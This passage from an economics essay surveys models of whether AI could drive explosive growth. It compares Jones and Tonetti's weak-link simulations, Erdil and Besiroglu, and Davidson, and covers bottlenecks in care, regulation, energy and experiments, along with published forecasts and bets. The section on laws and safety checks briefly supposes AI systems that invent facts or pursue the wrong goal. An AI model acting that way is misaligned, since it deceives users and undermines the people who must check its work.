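Later versions have changed the fast simulation most. In February, Charles Jones presented a single simulation in which income in 2060 was 19% above trend. In the slow case, that figure was 13% in the March paper and 15% in slides Jones presented in May. In the fast case, which the May slides call "Moore's Law everywhere", growth in 2040 went from just under 10% in the March paper to 13% in the slides, and income around 2050 went from 7.4 to 23.5 times its trend level. In July, Bayesian Investor also reported 13% growth in the fast case, from a draft with σ = 0.2. A lower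 σ should slow growth, so some other assumption, probably the rate at which machines improve, must have become more favourable.

Jones's overall view has changed less than his numbers. In his essay in the Summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, according to Conversable Economist, he still expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Over the longer run, though, he predicts in his May slides that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

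### Could most of the gains come at the end?

Erdil and Besiroglu draw a different conclusion from the same weak-link assumption. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automation adds little at first, and the final bottlenecks disappear only when the last tasks are automated. A steady pace of automation would then produce slow growth followed by a sudden burst.

In a hypothetical economy with σ = 0.3, machines take over 1% of today's tasks each year for a hundred years. Each automated task becomes 100 times as productive, and workers and equipment move freely between tasks. Output grows 1.4% in the first year and reaches 2.5 times its starting level after fifty years, 17 times after ninety, and 100 times after a hundred. Growth in the final year is 36%.

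If machines instead take over 1.7% of the *remaining* tasks each year, with everything else the same, growth starts at about 2.3% and slowly declines. There is no burst of growth, because the last tasks take longer and longer to automate. Machines take about 95 years to take over the first 80% of tasks, not much more than the 80 years in the steady case. But getting from 80% to 99% takes another 176 years instead of 19. Each forecast therefore depends mainly on how quickly the last fifth of tasks is assumed to be automated.

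A late burst is also consistent with Jones and Tonetti's work. Growth explodes in their full-automation case, and Jones's essay says that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. They disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about when the burst would come. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation. They base this on estimates of how much more computing power the hardest tasks would need than the easiest, and on how quickly computing power grows.

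*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests what happens if automation stops early. It starts with a 2023 model by Davidson, in which AI can do more tasks as developers train it with more computing power, and adds a permanent limit on the share of tasks AI can do.

| Largest share of tasks that AI can do | Peak growth of world output | Years with growth of 10% or more |
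|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037, without end |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

If automation stops at 80% of the work people do now, growth in Davidson's model still peaks at 44% before it fades. This looks much more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti's case in which 3% of tasks are never automated, but their 3% is a share of all tasks, including the 81% that machines already do. By that count, the fifth of current work left unautomated in Davidson's case is about 4% of all tasks.

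The two models therefore leave a similar amount of work to people, and much of the difference between their results comes from the pace of automation. In a version of the Davidson model without a limit, full automation comes only five years after growth reaches double digits. At the current rate in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, machines would need about 95 years to take on four fifths of the work people do today.

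Jones and Tonetti also list GATE, a scenario explorer that Epoch AI released in 2025, among the works suggesting that explosive growth is possible. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Epoch's model uses the semi-endogenous approach, in which ideas get harder to find and growth depends on adding research effort. Jones and Tonetti use the same approach, so it cannot explain why they expect growth to accelerate more slowly.

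### Criticisms of the slow forecast

In March 2026, Coey argued that an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's model contained little specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, although inventors have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Coey also suggests adding digital workers that society can accumulate through investment. The network model by Davidson and colleagues includes the separate research sectors that Coey has in mind.

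Coey's other objection is that AI may make research more productive, for instance by helping scientists combine earlier work, which would raise φ. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them. In Jones and Tonetti's formulas, raising φ from −2 to −1 increases Φ in the slow simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode. But their rough formula for the date of the explosion, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth), puts it more than a century away at 2% initial growth. A moderate improvement in research would therefore change the long-run outcome but have little effect on growth over the next few decades.

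The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects faster automation. It expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fast simulation, because robots should match a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti suggest that tasks such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring a renovated building may need people for several decades. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

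The argument is that AI systems can now carry over what they learn from one task to another, which earlier machines could not, so the old trend no longer applies. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a break. Bayesian Investor's evidence for the break is that the AI evaluation organisation METR has measured growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. These measurements are good evidence of rapid progress in cognitive work, but applying them to physical work requires a further assumption.

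Early general-purpose robots would not guarantee 30% growth either. In the earlier Y = AK example, full automation gives only 5% growth at first if machines produce no more per dollar than capital does now. Bayesian Investor expects Jones's model to produce the higher forecast once it includes the earlier dates, but reports no simulation of this.

Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and say reality is probably somewhere between them. Bayesian Investor's forecast is outside that range. In his May slides, Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason to expect delay, because more than twenty years have passed since the 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles. That is good evidence that a machine can take decades to go from a demonstration to widespread use, but it comes from a period when engineers had to develop a separate system for almost every task.

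## Which tasks and inputs could stay scarce?

A task can hold back output for two reasons. People may have to do it, in which case output depends on the number of workers and how much each gets done. Or machines may do it but hardly improve at it. Discussions of bottlenecks often fail to distinguish between these, although replacing every worker would solve only the shortage of labour.

Aghion and colleagues cover both cases by giving each task its own productivity, aᵢ:

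Y = (∫₀¹ (aᵢXᵢ)^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

If a superintelligent AI makes productivity aᵢ infinite for most tasks, only the remaining tasks limit output. If people do a remaining task, its input Xᵢ can grow only as fast as the workforce, but if machines do it, society can keep adding machines even if aᵢ never rises again.

Davidson points out that if machines do everything and technology has reached a physical ceiling, A_max, output still grows at sA_max − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. If s is 20% and δ is 5%, machines must produce 1.75 times their cost every year for output to grow 30% a year, compared with about 0.4 times today. Growth could therefore be very fast after technology stops improving, but only if society can build more of every input it needs.

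### Physical work and care

Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks likely to need people for several decades includes night care for patients with dementia, rewiring renovated buildings, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. The list mixes tasks machines can't do with tasks people may not want them to do. Rewiring is the first kind, since a building's owner wants wiring that works and doesn't care who installs it. Sport is the second, because fans want to watch people. Night care depends partly on skill and partly on what the patient and family will accept.

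Electricians may continue to do rewiring because every old building is different and much of what they know is not written down. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much such details matter. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, suggests that a robot might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because the training data arrives only that fast. But once an AI system is trained, developers can copy it to every robot that can use it, which is not possible with an apprentice's skill.

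Bayesian Investor thinks that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint on robots. If so, money and engineers should solve much of the problem, but cost is still an obstacle. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000 for an artificial worker doesn't include a body, and they cite a 2015 price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot. If every artificial worker needed such a robot, 30% growth would, by their formula, require the economy to invest 83% of its output instead of 20%. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, since many jobs need no robot, robots can work at night and prices should fall, but it suggests that a robot's body could cost more than the AI that controls it.

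Bayesian Investor adds that any care work left to people won't be needed to expand an industrial empire like Elon Musk's. This is a fair point about factories and power stations, which could multiply without nurses. But GDP counts care at the price people pay for it, so if care took up most spending, measured growth would slow even while industrial output grew very quickly.

### Services people want from a person

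Computers play chess better than any human, yet the best human players still earn money from tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu use this example to explain how a task could stay human after machines have mastered it. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the example of coffee shops, where customers pay for a barista although a machine can make an excellent cup. Caring for small children is harder to automate, because they need affection and may be unable to form a healthy bond with even a competent robot.

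These examples show that the preference exists, but not how much of the economy it covers. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of current tasks. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between consumer goods, they find that output could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Most of that increase comes from the choice of σ. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 and the same shares, output could rise only 27- to 72-fold, even if all workers moved into the tasks that still require a human.

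Davidson also argues that because tastes differ, a group that doesn't mind machines replacing human services could grow explosively and come to dominate world output. He adds that if human services took nearly all spending, the share going to weapons and control of resources would have to fall towards zero, and he doubts every country would allow that. The argument about weapons is persuasive because a government's need for them depends on what its rivals have. Competition between countries would keep GDP growing, though partly through an arms race that leaves nobody better off.

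### Laws and safety checks

Rules can reserve work for people even when customers would happily use a machine. Clancy lists licensed professions from medicine and law to plumbing and cosmetology, and thinks people may insist on human decision-makers in courts and politics. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* (2021), a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones expects doctors, lawyers and unionised public employees to resist being displaced.

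Davidson replies that AI could do most of the work while a qualified person gives legal approval. If approval took 5% of the time that a doctor now spends on a case, the same doctors could handle 20 times as many. That only works if the approval is a formality. If the law required the doctor to examine the patient again, AI would save much less time. Davidson also expects places with looser rules to prosper and others to copy them.

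Erdil and Besiroglu think AI regulation will resemble nuclear arms control, which limits proliferation but doesn't fully prevent it. Their historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery. From the 1780s onwards smugglers often got both out, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up on the restrictions. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about whether countries will let a technology displace their own workers. Benjamin Jones notes that most of the world's people live in countries that fail to use existing technologies, often because of how those countries are governed.

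Safety concerns could keep people in work even if no law requires it. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. If this problem isn't fully solved, and systems sometimes invent facts or pursue the wrong goal, companies may choose to have a person check each result or to leave important decisions entirely to people. In the model, both choices raise the unautomated share (f).

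In their unfavourable case, Erdil and Besiroglu set f at 25% and σ at about 1/3. They write in their discussion of alignment that these values could quite plausibly block explosive growth. But in their discussion of human preferences, they find that the same values let output rise 8-fold, enough for explosive growth if it happens within a decade. The two conclusions differ partly because of timing. An 8-fold rise takes about eight years at 30% a year, but spread over twenty years it is only 11% a year. The 8-fold rise also depends on all workers moving to the remaining tasks. If none do, output only doubles. Whether workers can move matters a lot for safety checks, because a displaced driver can't easily become the person who supervises a surgical robot.

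### Land, energy and the laws of physics

Aghion and colleagues use power plants to illustrate a slowly improving input unrelated to labour. Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. With steam at 600°C and cooling water at 27°C, the limit is 66% for any design. Computers, by contrast, became about 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016.

Even if efficiency reaches a limit, people can still build more power plants as long as there is enough energy and land. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people consume, and that built-up land could expand about 100-fold. Their land figures, 1.5 million square kilometres built up out of 100 million habitable, give 67-fold. A 67-fold expansion would allow sixteen years of growth at 30% a year, even with no gain in efficiency.

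These are outer limits. Using all of that land would mean building over every farm and forest, and costs and political resistance would rise long before then. Still, the calculation is a good answer to the claim that physical limits must stop explosive growth before it starts. Bayesian Investor expects energy rather than labour to be the main weak link after 2030. That may well be right, but the speed of building power plants will matter sooner than the supply of sunlight. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, so 30% growth would require building roughly three times as fast.

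### Journeys, experiments and new ideas

Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but Benjamin Jones points out that adding more of these cars doesn't get anyone to work sooner. It could even make traffic worse. Shortening the trip requires inventing a faster way to travel. Growth then depends on research, which has slow inputs of its own.

The time needed for experiments could stay scarce. Jones writes that if an AI needs a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories, it will wait quite a while for the answer. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to six, and more thinking would not cut it further. Tamay Besiroglu replies that AI could run many experiments in parallel, design them better and replace some with simulations. Clancy calls such replies speculative.

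Running projects in parallel helps most when they don't depend on each other. A thousand drug programmes that take six years each can deliver a steady stream of drugs after the first six years. Delays add up only when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The time experiments take is therefore a strong reason to expect explosive growth to start late, but a weaker reason to think it can't happen.

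Good ideas could also stay scarce. Aghion and colleagues compare them to the fish in a pond, which can run out. Davidson accepts that ideas have become harder to find on average but notes large differences between fields. The exponent φ, which is positive when past discoveries speed up later ones, is about −2.1 for the US economy. He cites estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. Progress in making AI could therefore accelerate while most other research slows.

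Davidson also thinks that once people have all the therapy and legal advice they want, AI could turn to inventing new things they value. His example is radical life extension, for which people might pay a great deal. Models with a fixed list of tasks leave out such inventions, which is a weakness. Jones and Tonetti treat most inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when tractors replaced oxen. They also tried a version of their model with new products, which was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. Life extension would also be slow to test, since proving that a treatment adds decades to life could take decades.

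### What has happened since 2021?

Benjamin Jones's 2021 doubt that machine learning would come close to taking over general cognitive functions is out of date. Charles Jones and Tonetti write in their March 2026 draft that language models increasingly do some of software engineers' coding, and that specialised models automate parts of research. The online copy of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues has an example from mathematics, where Charles Jones marks a step in one of the singularity proofs as wrong, credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof, and links to an "elegant proof" by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

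This progress also makes some examples of weak links less convincing. Charles Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are cognitive work too, and there is no obvious reason people must keep making them. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, Benjamin Jones still argues from the history of innovation that automation never takes over everything. That history mostly concerns machines that each did a few things, so it is a doubtful guide to AI that can learn many kinds of work. His points about traffic and experiments don't depend on that history.

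There is less evidence for physical work. Bayesian Investor cites two research systems, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, as signs that better software can make existing robot hardware more dexterous. Third Way, a US think tank, says robots are improving every week but still asks when useful consumer robots will arrive. Robots that handle objects well in a laboratory are still some way from being able to rewire an old house, and further from being trusted by a family to care for a frightened patient.

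We can't tell from growth figures which tasks will stay human. Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with σ at 0.3, the gain would be only 18% even if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Modest productivity growth is therefore compatible with extremely capable AI, and a modest rise would not show that the last tasks are about to be automated. It would also be hard to separate AI's contribution from that of a recovery or an investment boom.

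Growth figures can test predictions of when growth will speed up. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth exceeds 6% by 2030, so growth of 2% or 3% that year would be strong evidence against it. Measurement errors are unlikely to hide an explosion in growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014.

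*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets a more demanding test. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US GDP per person rises at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. A 15% rise is half the usual threshold for explosive growth. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so the bet breaks even if the chance of such a rise is 20%.

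### How likely is explosive growth?

The published probabilities differ partly because some assume that advanced AI arrives and others do not.

| Who | Date | Probability of explosive growth | Assumes advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, conclusion | June 2021 | more than 10% this century | no |
| Davidson, appendix summary | June 2021 | about 30% by 2100 | no |
| Clancy, in Clancy and Besiroglu | June 2023 | 10% to 20% | yes |
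| Besiroglu, in Clancy and Besiroglu | June 2023 | 65% | yes |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, introduction | 2023 | about even this century | no |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, discussion | 2023 | about even this century | yes |

Davidson's figures are compatible, because "more than 10%" is a minimum. He got it by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures are harder to reconcile. If the odds are even whether or not one assumes advanced AI, then advanced AI must be almost certain this century. But in the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu put the chance of such AI at about 80%. Multiplying that by his 65% gives 52%, so "about even" fits best as the estimate that doesn't assume advanced AI.

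Later statements have mostly moved towards faster growth. Understanding AI reports that Davidson sees a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. With his old minimum of one third, that implies at least a 17% chance of explosive growth from AI arriving by then, though he has not made this forecast himself. Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu used to work, now thinks explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected. This view is based partly on a model in which the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project, a gap Epoch itself finds puzzling.

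Erdil and Besiroglu have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a financial interest in the question. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* describes them as convinced that explosive growth will come, with the economy doubling every year, but as doubtful that AI will match people in all areas before 2045.
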